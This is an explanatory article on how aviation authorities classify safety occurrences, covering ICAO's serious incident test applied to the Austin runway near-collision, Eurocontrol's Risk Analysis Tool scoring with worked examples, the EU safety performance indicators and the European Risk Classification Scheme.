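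The FedEx crew were the defence that worked. They had heard the radio calls, were worried about the 737, and reacted within seconds. The other defences were limited. The controller hesitated to send the 767 around once it was within two miles, for fear that the 737 was already lifting off. When the FedEx first officer radioed the Southwest crew to abort, they continued the take-off. The event was therefore a serious incident under ICAO's test.

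People may still disagree about how much luck was involved, but this does not affect the classification, because ICAO treats a single weak defence and providence alike. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy credited the FedEx crew's "heroic actions", according to AirlineGeeks' *Cascade of Events Led to Last Year's Austin Incursion* (2024). The NTSB report also calls it "fortunate" that the first officer saw the other aircraft. The 767 was landing automatically, and the first officer's job was to watch the instruments. Looking outside was good judgement, but seeing anything through that fog was partly chance. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* labels the event only an "incident", though the NTSB investigated it in depth.

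### If a warning had come a minute earlier

If the FedEx cockpit had contained a system that detects traffic on the runway, an alarm could have sounded at about 06:39:40, as the 737 turned onto the runway, and the crew could have abandoned the landing more than two miles out. Such systems are under development. One manufacturer simulated the Austin event and told the NTSB that its system would have given the FedEx crew two caution alerts and the Southwest crew an advisory and two cautions.

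If both crews had had alarms, the controller would still have made the same mistake in the same fog, and a collision would still have been credible. But if the FedEx crew had missed their alarm, the Southwest crew might have responded to theirs, the controller would have had time to cancel the take-off, and the first officer could still have looked out of the window. Several defences would have had to fail before the aircraft collided, so the event would probably have been an ordinary incident. The ATSB applied the same reasoning to the light aircraft that sank too low in cloud.

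A strict assessor could argue that these remaining defences were weak. The controller believed that the 737 would soon be gone, and the first officer saw it only from a height of about 150 feet. ICAO asks officials to consider how robust the defences are, but does not say how to weigh several weak ones against one strong one.

The earlier warning would have changed the classification without removing any of the causes. The tower would still have had no ground surveillance, and its controllers would still have had no low-visibility training in the previous two years. Pilots would still have had no instruction to tell controllers when they needed extra time on a runway. The NTSB's seven new recommendations addressed these weaknesses, which an authority free to ignore an ordinary incident might never have found. But if every event that ended with a timely alarm counted as serious, the category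 would no longer distinguish narrow escapes from other events.

### Do near-misses share their causes with accidents?

ICAO states that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result, which is the reason for investigating both. If this is true, investigators can learn from a near-miss what they would otherwise learn from a crash. Austin is a good example, because the controller's assumption, the missing equipment and the unannounced stop on the runway would have been the same if the aircraft had collided.

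The NTSB calls the controller's mistake expectation bias, the tendency to perceive what one expects, and says it has found such errors in "numerous accidents and incidents". This is some evidence that accidents and incidents share causes, although the two examples the NTSB gives, at San Francisco in 2017 and New York in 2023, were both near-misses.

The idea of linking minor events to major ones is much older than ICAO's serious incident category. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that all three kinds of accident had the same causes, and that reducing minor events would reduce major ones in proportion.

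Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, disputed this in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check the ratio, and his account of it changed between editions of his book. Manuele also argued that employers who had reduced minor injuries had not reduced serious ones as much. Similarly, preventing turbulence injuries in aviation does little to prevent crashes.

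But these criticisms mainly concern the ratio. Events can share causes without occurring in any fixed proportion, as Wright and van der Schaaf argued in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004). They compared the causes of British railway events that led to injury or death, to damage, or to nothing worse than a near-miss. Only three of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions. This supports the idea of shared causes, although a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and findings from railways may not apply to airlines.

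ICAO makes a weaker assumption than Heinrich did. It compares each serious incident with the accident it nearly became, so it need not assume that minor injuries predict crashes. A near collision on a runway can be a good guide to runway collisions even if it is no guide to turbulence.

The phrase "only in the result" overstates how alike accidents and serious incidents are. In a near-miss, some defence usually worked, and that same defence may be missing when people die. At Austin, it was a first officer who was worried enough to look up. Investigators who studied only near-misses would see many crews who noticed the danger and few who did not, so they also need to study accidents to learn how the last defence fails.

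Near-misses can also leave less evidence. Both aircraft at Austin had cockpit voice recorders that kept only the last two hours of sound. Both kept flying, so the recorders overwrote the conversations the NTSB wanted to hear. By April 2024, the NTSB had counted at least 18 accident and incident investigations since October 2018 in which it had lost recordings this way.

### How consistently investigators draw the line

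The ATSB warns that some serious incidents may go uninvestigated because classification is left to each state's discretion. *Identification of serious incidents*, a set of ICAO training slides, acknowledges that authorities have difficulty deciding which incidents to investigate. Inconsistency in classification is hard to measure because there is no independent record of how close each event came to an accident.

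Siow (2025), in *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models*, tried to predict whether authorities had classed an event as an incident or a serious incident. Siow collected 475 events from 2011 to 2022 that various authorities had investigated, and recorded which of 61 features were present in each, such as the landing phase, bad weather, a loss of separation or an engine fire. Siow then trained five types of model on 80 per cent of the events and used them to predict the classification of the rest, repeating this 100 times for each type with different random splits.

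The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its average accuracy was 0.77, equivalent to classifying about 73 of 95 test events correctly. About 60 per cent of the events were ordinary incidents, so labelling every event an incident would have got about 57 right. The features therefore carry information about how authorities classify events, but the model still misclassified more than a fifth of them.

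The model's result of 0.77 does not measure how consistently people classify events. Authorities may have classified similar events differently, in which case no model could match them all. But the features also leave out much of what investigators consider. They record that two aircraft lost separation, but not whether the aircraft missed each other by 150 feet or half a mile, and they include little about which defences remained. Two events with the same features could rightly belong in different categories. A larger collection of reports might also have produced a better model.

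The choice of events also matters because all of them had led to an investigation, and authorities tend to investigate the more worrying or instructive ordinary incidents. These are probably harder to tell from serious incidents than typical minor reports are. Most of the period also came before ICAO introduced its test, so the result cannot show whether the test has made classification more consistent.

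A workshop in Bratislava in April 2023 compared human judgements more directly. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) invited 80 people from 29 states and 14 organisations to discuss eight case studies, according to its *ACC workshop on the treatment of serious incidents* (2023). Siow reports that 75 participants, in nine groups, classified the cases before learning what the authorities had decided. They agreed on six cases and were divided on two. Siow's model gave the same answer as all or most of the participants in five of the eight cases.

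The authority's classification was available for only four of the cases. The participants' majority view matched the authority's final decision in three of them, and so did the model's classification. Four cases are far too few to show that either is better. Siow does not report how many groups took each side in the divided cases, so readers cannot calculate a standard measure of agreement. The authorities volunteered the cases, which may have been unusually difficult.

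In one case, every participant chose "serious incident", but some did so because the crew had not followed the rules, some because they wanted an investigation to find out more, and some because of the aircraft's weight. None of these reasons is about how close the event came to an accident. In another case, the authority first chose "incident", then changed it to "serious incident" to draw attention to a safety problem.

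Siow suggests that a model could give investigators a baseline opinion free of individual bias. The model would at least give the same answer whenever it received the same features. But it learned from the authorities' classifications, so if some authorities chose the category because they wanted an investigation, the model has learned to reproduce those choices too.

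## Eurocontrol's severity classes for air traffic events

ICAO's test sorts every event short of an accident into one of two categories. Air traffic service providers need a finer scale because they receive many reports of aircraft coming too close and have to decide which to deal with first. Eurocontrol gives them five severity classes and a points system for assigning them, the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT). Users of the RAT grade severity by what happened in the encounter, except for technical failures, which they grade by what the failure could have caused.

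### The five classes and two extra marks

The definitions below come from EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2013), which tells states and service providers how to apply the RAT.

| Class | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious incident | There was a high probability of an accident |
| B | Major incident | An aircraft nearly collided with another aircraft, the ground or an obstacle, and its safety may have been compromised |
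| C | Significant incident | An accident, or an event in class A or B, could have happened if people had not managed the risk within safety margins, or if another aircraft had been nearby |
| D | Not determined | The evidence is missing, inconclusive or contradictory |
| E | No safety effect | The event has no safety significance |

The letters are not in order of severity, because E is the mildest class and an event in D could have been anything from harmless to nearly fatal. Class A has the same definition as a serious incident in Annex 13, but investigators assign it by adding up points rather than by considering which defences remained. The definitions of A and B overlap, since a near collision often involves a high probability of an accident. In practice, investigators use the points to choose between them.

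Technical failures, such as the loss of a control centre's radios, can also fall into a class above A, called AA, which means "Total inability to provide safe ATM services" (ATM is air traffic management). AA covers a sudden, unmanaged loss of the whole service or of the controllers' awareness of the traffic, and a service whose information is totally corrupted. For technical failures, A means "Serious inability to provide safe ATM services". EASA treats both AA and A as equivalent to a serious incident.

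Investigators enter the mark N when the air traffic service provider contributed nothing to an event. N describes only the provider's part, so the event as a whole still receives a class. If a private pilot makes a navigation error and strays into controlled airspace with no other aircraft nearby, Eurocontrol's 2020 manual recommends N for the provider and E or higher, such as C, for the event as a whole. When some commenters in a consultation pointed out that the RAT had no severity N, EASA agreed, and its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2015/028/R* (2015) states that N "is not a severity category".

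### From ESARR 2 to the Risk Analysis Tool

The classes come from ESARR 2, Eurocontrol's safety requirement on reporting and assessing air traffic occurrences. It requires each state to ensure that someone determines the severity of occurrences, classifies the risk they posed and records the results. States could choose their own method, and several organisations already had one.

Eurocontrol's *Harmonisation of Safety Occurrence Severity and Risk Assessment* (2005) compares four of these methods and concludes that none fully met the requirement. Britain's air traffic service provider, NATS, and its French counterpart scored events only if air traffic control had played a part, and neither estimated how likely an event was to happen again. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority did estimate this, but only from past events. ICAO's classification of near collisions covered little beyond the risk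 of collision.

Eurocontrol kept NATS's practice of asking investigators a fixed set of questions and having a panel review the results. It put the questions on mark sheets, with points for each answer, and the RAT developed from these sheets. The aim was to find out how much people and equipment, rather than luck, had prevented a collision.

The RAT also has a section for estimating how likely an event is to recur. Poor procedures, missing equipment and staff shortages count towards that estimate but not towards severity. Eurocontrol reasoned that including them in the severity would mean grading the organisation rather than the occurrence.

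The European Union later made the RAT part of its performance scheme for air traffic services. A state or provider may use another method if it can show EASA that the results are comparable.

### Points for closeness

To score a loss of separation, investigators first calculate what percentage of the required minimum distance remained when the aircraft were closest. They do this for both horizontal and vertical distance and use the higher percentage, because aircraft that keep most of their vertical distance are in little danger even if one passes directly over the other.

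They then score how fast the aircraft were closing when they lost separation, using the worse of the horizontal and vertical values. A high closing speed leaves little time to react, so a fast encounter can be more dangerous than a slow one that brings the aircraft closer together. If the aircraft had already crossed and were flying apart when they lost separation, the closing speed scores zero.

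| Share of the minimum distance kept | Points | Closing speed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | None | 0 |
| More than 75% | 1 | Up to 85 knots or 1,000 feet per minute | 1 |
| More than 50%, up to 75% | 3 | Up to 205 knots or 2,000 feet per minute | 2 |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 7 | Up to 700 knots or 4,000 feet per minute | 4 |
| 25% or less | 10 | Faster than that | 5 |

In the pass over Austria, the aircraft were half a mile apart horizontally, 10 per cent of the required five miles, and 300 feet apart vertically, 30 per cent of the required 1,000 feet. Investigators would use the 30 per cent figure, which scores 7. A closing speed of 500 knots would add 4.

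Under the 2020 manual, the panel may lower the score for closing speed by one step, for example from 4 to 3, if there is good evidence that both crews could see each other and could have acted independently.

### Points for control

The other seven items concern what EASA calls controllability, or how much control people had over the situation. They follow the barriers in roughly the order the barriers operate.

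| Item | Points in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Did the controller detect the conflict? | In time 0, late 3, not at all 5 |
| Did the controller have a plan to resolve it? | Adequate 0, inadequate 3, none 5 |
| Did people carry out the plan? | Controller: correctly 0, inadequately 3, not at all 5. Pilots: 0, 5 or 10 |
| Did the ground alert work? | Yes 0, no 5 |
| Did people restore separation after losing it? | Controller: correctly 0, inadequately 5, not at all 10. Pilots: 0, 6 or 15 |
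| Did the cockpit warning work? | Yes 0, no 10 |
| Did the pilots respond to the danger? | Effectively 0, insufficiently 10, wrongly or not at all 15 |

If a controller never detected the conflict, EASA tells investigators to enter 5 points for each of the first three items, because the controller could not have made a plan or carried one out. This one lapse therefore adds 15 points, as many as the closest and fastest possible encounter.

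If a pilot caused the conflict, for example by climbing past the assigned height, the controller could not have planned for it. Investigators then enter zero for the controller's detection, planning and execution, and give the points for execution to the pilot. On the 2020 manual's scale, a pilot who overshoots by up to 400 feet and corrects it unprompted gets 1 point, and one who deliberately departs from the assigned height gets 10.

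The 2020 manual also divides late detection more finely than EASA did in 2013. A controller who notices the conflict late but without help gets 1 point, and one who needs a prompt from a colleague, a pilot or an alarm gets 2. The score is 3 only if a different controller has to detect the conflict.

The ground alert, an alarm on the controller's screen, adds points to the severity score only if it should have sounded and did not. A control centre without this alarm scores zero for it, so it gets a better severity score than a centre whose alarm broke down. Investigators can account for the missing equipment when they estimate how likely the event is to recur.

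Investigators enter zero for a cockpit warning if controllers had already given adequate instructions before the crews reacted to it, because the instructions would have worked without the warning.

### From points to a class

Investigators add up the points for closeness and control, and the total determines the class:

| Total | Class |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | E, no safety effect |
| 10–17 | C, significant incident |
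| 18–30 | B, major incident |
| Higher than 31 | A, serious incident |

These are EASA's bands from 2013, and none of them includes an event with exactly 31 points. EASA probably meant 31 to be in class A, since there are no gaps between the other bands.

An event can easily reach 31 points. In the pass over Austria, closeness would score 11 at a closing speed of 500 knots, and the undetected conflict would add 15. The crews' response would add nothing because they followed their cockpit warnings, and the screen alarm would add nothing if it sounded as designed. If the controller did nothing useful after the alarm, that would add 10 points, for a total of 36 and class A. If the controller gave an instruction too late to help, a panel could score the recovery as inadequate rather than absent, which would add 5 points instead of 10, for a total of 31.

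Closeness alone can contribute at most 15 points, which is not enough for class B. Two airliners could in principle pass within metres of each other and the event would be classed as only a significant incident, provided that the controllers and pilots had acted correctly and the equipment had worked. This is unlikely, because aircraft rarely come that close unless somebody has made a mistake. The RAT's severity score depends heavily on control because Eurocontrol reasons that if people had some control over a tight situation, they achieved the remaining distance themselves rather than by luck.

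### A worked example with two classes

EASA illustrates the scoring with two aircraft that kept 60 per cent of the required horizontal distance and 30 per cent of the required vertical distance. The aircraft were closing at 160 knots horizontally and 3,000 feet per minute vertically. Investigators calculate one score for the event overall and another for the ground side, meaning the controllers and their equipment.

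| Item | What happened | Overall | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 60% of the minimum | 3 | 3 |
| Closing speed | 3,000 feet per minute | 4 | 4 |
| Detection | Controller detected the conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | Inadequate | 3 | 3 |
| Execution | Inadequate by the controller, correct by the pilots | 3 | 3 |
| Ground alert | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Cockpit warning | Needed, but did not sound | 10 | 0 |
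| Pilot response to the warning | Not applicable | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **23** | **13** |
| **Class** | | **B** | **C** |

Closeness adds 7 points to both the overall score and the ground score. Control adds 16 points to the overall score but only 6 to the ground score. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the failed cockpit warning, which made the encounter more dangerous but was outside the controllers' influence.

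The ground score can also be higher than the overall score. If the warning had sounded and done much to restore separation, investigators would have entered zero for it in the overall score and 10 in the ground score. The totals would then have been 13 overall and 23 for the ground, so the event would have been in class C overall and class B for the ground. The ground score would have been higher because the controllers had left it to the cockpit equipment to prevent a collision.

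Keeping two scores is reasonable because the danger to passengers doesn't always reflect how well the controllers performed. In 2005 Eurocontrol asked regulators to use the overall score when publishing safety data, and suggested the ground score as a measure of the provider's performance. But both scores use the same letters and names, so anyone who reads that an event was a "major incident" needs to know which score the term refers to.

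### When information is missing

Investigators leave an item blank when they lack evidence or cannot agree. Blank items add no points, so an event with many of them may look safer than it was. EASA guards against this with a reliability factor, which measures how much of the mark sheet the investigators could complete.

The reliability factor is out of 100 points, with 20 for separation and 10 for each of the other eight items. If an item has both a ground part and a pilot part, each counts for half. An item that investigators know does not apply counts in full, because they have established a fact about the event. If the factor is below 70, the event goes into class D whatever its severity score.

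EASA shows the effect by removing some of the evidence from its worked example. Investigators no longer know whether the controller detected the conflict, what the pilots did or whether there was a cockpit warning. The points they can still establish add up to 13, enough for class C. But the reliability factor is only 60, so the event is in class D.

This rule applies even when the known points already put an event in class A. EASA acknowledges that more evidence could not lower the class in that case, but it still wants the event recorded as "not determined" so that somebody notices the missing data. As a result, a very dangerous encounter can end up in the same class as a trivial one with poor records.

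A provider that knows everything its own controllers and equipment did, but has no information from the airlines, can complete the criteria for separation, closing speed, detection, planning and the ground alert, plus half of execution and half of recovery. This gives a reliability factor of exactly 70. EASA accepts a result at 70. Eurocontrol's 2020 manual recommends class D at 70 or below in one passage, but elsewhere only below 70. Under the manual, investigators or the panel make the final decision, so two providers with equally complete records could treat the same event differently.

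### Technical failures

An equipment failure may involve no encounter between aircraft to score, so investigators look up its severity in a table. They record which service the failure affected, what the equipment did, whether the failure was total or partial, how much of the control centre it affected, and how many aircraft or radio frequencies it involved. National experts agreed in advance on the severity of each realistic combination of these factors.

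These are some of the entries for the radio link between controllers and aircraft in an area control centre, in each case for a failure that affects all communications:

| Failure | Severity |
|---|---|
| Total loss across the whole centre | AA |
| Total loss in one sector | A |
| Total loss at one controller's position | B |
| Partial loss across the whole centre | C |

In one of EASA's examples, a sector loses contact with all its aircraft for 72 seconds. The centre has determined that such a loss begins to affect operations after 20 seconds, so the failure is long enough to count, and it is in class A. In another example, several sectors lose their backup frequencies but can still use the main ones. The centre's procedures require it to limit traffic after 30 minutes without a backup. A five-minute loss of the backup is in class E, and a two-hour loss is in class C.

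Eurocontrol designed the table to give a failure the same severity class whether it happens at the busiest time of day or at night with few aircraft in the sector. It argues that the provider would have to make the same repairs in either case. The 2020 manual therefore requires a score even if light traffic or good weather meant that controllers needed no special measures.

Several commenters asked EASA in 2015 to drop this rule for failures that had no consequences at the time. EASA refused because it wanted the severity to reflect the risk a failure had posed, not only an outcome that might have been due to "providence". This is sensible for equipment, since the same fault could return at a busier hour. But class A for a loss of separation means that two aircraft came dangerously close or that people had little control over them, while class A for a radio failure at three in the morning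 may mean only that aircraft could have been in danger.

A technical failure can also lead to a loss of separation, in which case investigators score both occurrences. Some providers keep both severities in their statistics, and others keep only the higher one. Eurocontrol accepts either practice, so two providers with identical events can report different totals.

### Runway incursions

A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. Investigators score it on the same nine items and with the same bands, but there is no standard minimum distance to compare against, so they rate how far the event reduced the safety margin on a scale from 0 to 10. The bands for closing speed are lower than in the air, and runway-monitoring alarms replace the usual ground alert. Cockpit collision warnings are not normally available on a runway,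 so investigators consider whether the pilots or drivers saw each other.

The 2020 manual gives panels reference scores for judging the safety margin. For example, suppose a controller wrongly clears an aircraft to land while another is on the runway. The score is 1 to 3 if the landing aircraft abandons its approach between four miles and one mile out, 4 to 6 if it does so less than a mile out, and 10 if the crew acts so late that there is a high chance of a collision.

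The scoring still depends heavily on judgement, as the near collision at Austin shows. The safety margin would score 10, and the closing speed of a landing 767 would score 4. The tower had no ground alert, which scores zero, and the controller did not resolve the situation, which scores 10. The FedEx crew saw the other aircraft and climbed away, so their actions would add no points.

That leaves detection, planning and execution. The controller knew about both aircraft but misjudged how soon the 737 would leave. A panel could decide that the controller detected the conflict but made an inadequate plan, which would add 6 points for a total of 30, in class B. It could also decide that a controller who expects no conflict has not detected one, which would add 15 points for a total of 39, in class A.

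EASA also tells investigators to add points in low visibility because pilots cannot rely on seeing each other. The extra points would put the event in class A on either reading, but the first officer did see the 737, so a panel could reasonably leave them out. Class A seems right for such a narrow escape, but the total depends heavily on what the panel means by "detected".

ICAO has a separate scale for runway incursions, which mainly describes how much time and distance remained to avoid a collision. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, uses its first four categories. The letters look like Eurocontrol's, but two of them have different meanings:

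| Letter | Eurocontrol | ICAO's runway incursion scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious incident | A collision was narrowly avoided |
| B | Major incident | Significant potential for a collision, possibly requiring urgent evasive action |
| C | Significant incident | Ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| D | Not determined | No immediate safety consequences |
| E | No safety effect | Not enough information to judge |

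Austin would clearly be in category A on ICAO's scale, because officials using that scale don't have to decide what the controller had detected. The letter D has different meanings in European and American records. A European runway incursion in class D may have been extremely dangerous, while an American one in category D had no immediate consequences.

### The EU's performance indicators

The European Union sets performance targets for air traffic services over periods of several years. By the end of the period that ran to 2019, providers had to apply the RAT to every reported loss of separation and runway incursion with a ground class of A, B or C. The target was slightly circular, since a provider can know the class only after scoring the event.

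For the next period, the Union chose indicators that measure how often such events happen. EASA's *Measurement of the safety key performance indicator and safety performance indicators* (2019), a draft of the guidance for that period, explains how to calculate them:

| Indicator | Events that count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Runway incursions in a state | Medium or high risk under the ERCS | Take-offs and landings at the airports covered |
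| Losses of separation in a state | Medium or high risk under the ERCS | Hours of controlled flight in the state's airspace |
| Runway incursions at an airport | RAT ground class A, B or C, with a contribution from air traffic services | Take-offs and landings at the airport |
| Losses of separation for a provider | RAT ground class A, B or C, with a contribution from air traffic services | Hours of flight the provider controlled |

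Air traffic services here include the communication, navigation and surveillance equipment that supports controllers. The airport figures must cover at least the airports with 80,000 or more take-offs and landings under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally follow. Dividing by traffic makes comparisons between busy and quiet providers fairer.

The indicators for airports and providers leave out much of the detail in the RAT. An event in class A counts the same as one in class C, so a provider with more near collisions could still show an improvement if it had fewer minor events. However, the difference between 9 and 10 points decides whether an event counts.

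Events in class D do not count either. A provider with poor records may therefore have a better figure than one that investigates thoroughly, even if its airspace is no safer. Providers also score their own events, which gives them a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible scores. National supervisory authorities check the yearly figures and must explain any discrepancies to EASA. To detect a consistently lenient panel, however, they would need to examine individual mark sheets.

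Eurocontrol's Performance Review Commission tried to account for class D, the events with missing evidence, in a separate measure. *Composite Risk Index Methodology* describes the first version, since revised, which combines accidents, losses of separation, runway incursions, unauthorised entries into airspace and technical failures into one number. Analysts distribute class D events among the other classes in proportion to each state's or provider's past results. Poorly recorded events therefore still count towards the total, but the method assumes they are about as severe as the rest. That may be wrong if investigators collect less evidence about minor events.

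Unlike the EU's indicators, the index gives more weight to the more severe classes. The analysts set a range for each weight based on how people perceive the risks, then chose the combination that made the index vary least from year to year. This makes the index easier to follow, but it doesn't show that the weights match the actual danger.

### Fixed weights and panel decisions

The same doubt applies to the points in the RAT. In 2005 Eurocontrol wrote that it did not intend to rank the criteria by importance or allow trade-offs between them, but adding up points does both. A cockpit warning that fails to sound adds 10 points, the same as losing three quarters of the required distance. A very close pass can therefore get the same total as a more distant one with a failed warning, and the class alone does not show which occurred.

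Some of the points have changed since 2005. A pilot's failure to respond to a warning added 25 points to the overall score in the original mark sheet, but only 15 by 2013. A difference of 10 points is enough to move many events into another class. The band for very high closing speeds began at 600 knots in 2005 and at 700 knots in 2013. Both sets of points are defensible as expert judgements, but anyone comparing events over that period would have to rescore the older ones.

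Eurocontrol relies on panels to correct results that make no sense. Investigators can adjust the points for an item within set limits, and a panel can replace the final result. The 2020 manual says that such changes should be exceptions and that the panel should record its reasons. The software shows the class as investigators fill in the mark sheet, but they can hide it so they are not tempted to steer the score towards the class they expect.

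Panels make the results more sensible but less uniform. When Eurocontrol tested the mark sheets, different panels gave the same occurrence different scores if they had made extra assumptions without writing them down. If panels record their reasons, a reviewer can see whether they disagreed about the facts or the scoring. The software can store the panel's final result alongside the calculated one. A regulator could compare the two across many events to see how often a provider's panel overrides the points, and whether it usually does so in the provider's favour.

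## The European Risk Classification Scheme

The RAT grades only air traffic events. National regulators also receive reports of smoke in cabins, tugs that hit parked aircraft and airliners that run off runways. The European Commission adopted the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) in 2020 so that regulators could rank all of these on one scale.

An ERCS score is a letter and a number, such as X3. The letter gives the severity of the worst likely accident. The number, which the Commission calls the probability, shows how close the occurrence came to that accident, with lower numbers meaning closer. A 0 means that the accident happened, and a 9 means that strong barriers remained to prevent it. Unless the worst likely accident happened, the actual outcome does not affect the score.

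### Choosing the letter

Assessors choose one of ten types of accident, which the Commission calls key risk areas, and estimate how many people the accident could have killed. Some severity letters are not available for some types.

| Accident type | What it covers | Available letters |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne collision | An aircraft hits another aircraft or object in the air, other than birds and wildlife | X, S, M, I |
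| Aircraft upset | An aircraft departs unintentionally from normal flight and could crash out of control | X, S, M, I |
| Collision on runway | An aircraft hits another aircraft, a vehicle or a person on a runway or other designated landing area | X, S, M, I, E |
| Excursion | An aircraft leaves the runway or movement area without getting airborne | S, M, I, E |
| Fire, smoke and pressurisation | Conditions on an aircraft could become unsurvivable | X, S, M, I |
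| Ground damage | Operations on the ground away from a runway, or maintenance, damage an aircraft | M, I, E |
| Obstacle collision in flight | An airborne aircraft hits something rising from the ground, such as a building, tree or cable | X, S, M, I |
| Terrain collision | An aircraft hits the ground with no sign that the crew had lost control | X, S, M, I |
| Other injuries | People suffer injuries that fit no other type | S, M, I, E |
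| Security | Someone unlawfully interferes with aviation, physically or by a cyberattack | X, S, M, I, E |

The letter depends on the number of possible deaths:

| Possible deaths | Letter | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | X | An aircraft that could carry more than 100 passengers, or a freighter of that size |
| 20 to 100 | S | A medium-sized aircraft |
| 2 to 19 | M | A small certified aircraft |
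| 1 | I | An aircraft that needs no EASA certification |
| None | E | Injuries only |

A sixth letter, A, means that there was no likelihood of an accident.

An aircraft's size can determine the letter regardless of how many people were aboard. The FedEx 767 at Austin was carrying three people, but a freighter of its size counts as X. Scoring by size is quicker because a regulator can look up an aircraft type more easily than a passenger list, but the number of "possible fatalities" can then be far higher than the number of people at risk.

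The aircraft's location can also raise the letter. Even a two-seater counts as X if it is over a heavily populated area or a site such as a chemical plant. The Commission defines "populated area", which includes villages, but does not define "heavily populated area", so assessors must decide whether a suburb qualifies.

The Commission's descriptions of the letters do not quite match its table. The description of I covers an accident with a life-changing injury or substantial damage, even if nobody dies. But in the table, an accident with no possible deaths is an E, no matter how many serious injuries it causes. If a passenger never walks properly again after a fall in turbulence, an assessor could defend either letter.

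### Counting the barriers

Assessors work out the number from eight barriers, which the Commission lists in a fixed order and weights by strength.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Awareness of the situation, and action on it | 2 |
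| 5. Warning systems, and action on their warnings | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery from a potential accident | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including intangible barriers and providence | 1 |
| 8. Low energy | 1 |

Assessors first find the barrier that stopped the occurrence from becoming the worst likely accident. They then add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained. They do not count later barriers that failed or did not apply. They also exclude earlier barriers, because those did not prevent the accident.

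The number is half the total, rounded up, so it ranges from 1 for a total of 1 or 2 to 9 for a total of 17 or 18. If no barrier was left, the accident happened and the number is 0.

The low-energy barrier applies only to ground damage, excursions and other injuries. For an airborne collision, barriers 2 to 7 add up to 12, which gives a score of 6. A collision risk can therefore score 7 or more only if the assessor decides that the first barrier, design, stopped the collision.

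The barrier model does not measure distance. If cockpit warnings resolve two encounters and the later barriers remain in both, the encounters get the same number, even if the aircraft passed 100 feet apart in one and half a mile apart in the other. In the RAT, that difference could change the score by several points.

### Colours and numerical values

Each score has a numerical value, so that analysts can add up the risk from many occurrences. The value falls tenfold with each step up in the number:

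| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| S | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| M | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| I | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| E | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The same pattern continues to 9, where an X is worth 0.001. Every score with the letter A is worth nothing.

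The values in the first column are roughly proportional to the number of deaths. They would be exactly proportional, at 10,000 per death, if accidents in bands I, M, S and X killed 1, 10, 50 and 100 people respectively. The value stops rising above 100 deaths, so a collision that could kill 600 people has the same value as one that could kill 110.

Regulators can also use three colours to decide how urgently to act. The colours follow the numerical values:

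| Colour | Risk | Scores | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High | X0–X2, S0–S2, M0–M1, I0 | 5,000 or more |
| Yellow | Elevated | X3–X4, S3–S4, M2–M3, I1–I2, E0–E1 | 50 to 1,000 |
| Green | Low | X5–X9, S5–S9, M4–M9, I3–I9, E2–E9 | 10 or less |

### A level error scored five ways

Suppose an airliner with 180 seats climbs past its assigned level towards another aircraft. The worst likely accident is an airborne collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The number depends on what stopped the collision. If every later barrier remained, the scores would be:

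| What stopped the collision | Weights | Score | Value | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed the error and corrected it | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | X4 | 100 | Yellow |
| The crew followed a cockpit collision warning | 3 + 1 + 1 | X3 | 1,000 | Yellow |
| A pilot saw the other aircraft and swerved at the last second | 1 + 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Luck | 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Nothing, and the aircraft collided | 0 | X0 | 1,000,000 | Red |

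An accident avoided by a last-second manoeuvre gets the same score as one avoided by pure luck, because barrier totals of 1 and 2 both convert to a score of 1. ICAO's test also makes no distinction between the two cases.

The pass over Austria would also score X3, because the cockpit warnings prevented a collision. It was class A under the RAT, the highest class for an encounter between aircraft, but would be only yellow in the ERCS. If the aircraft had been business jets with four people aboard each, the score would have been M3, which has a tenth of the value.

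The near collision at Austin counts as a potential collision on a runway. If the assessor treats the FedEx crew's climb as a late recovery, it scores X1. But the crew were already worried about the 737 before they saw it, so an assessor could instead credit their situational awareness. The cockpit warnings could not have helped, so the total would be 2 + 1 + 1 and the score X2. Both scores are red, so the choice would not affect how urgently a regulator responded, but the numerical value of X1 is ten times that of X2.

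### A broken ankle and a near collision

The cabin crew member on the descent to Shanghai broke his ankle, which made that flight an accident under Annex 13. In the ERCS, the event plausibly falls under "other injuries" with no possible deaths. Because the injury happened, no barrier was left, so the score would be E0, with a value of 1,000. A near collision scored X1 has a value 100 times as high.

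EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* uses a similar comparison to explain why the scheme is useful. A very close near mid-air collision is classified as a serious incident, and substantial damage to an aircraft by a ground vehicle is classified as an accident, but EASA considers the serious incident the higher risk.

A regulator deciding which report to read first has good reason to start with the near collision, which hurt nobody but could have killed hundreds of people. This does not mean that the broken ankle mattered less to the man who suffered it, and a hundred broken ankles would be a great deal of harm.

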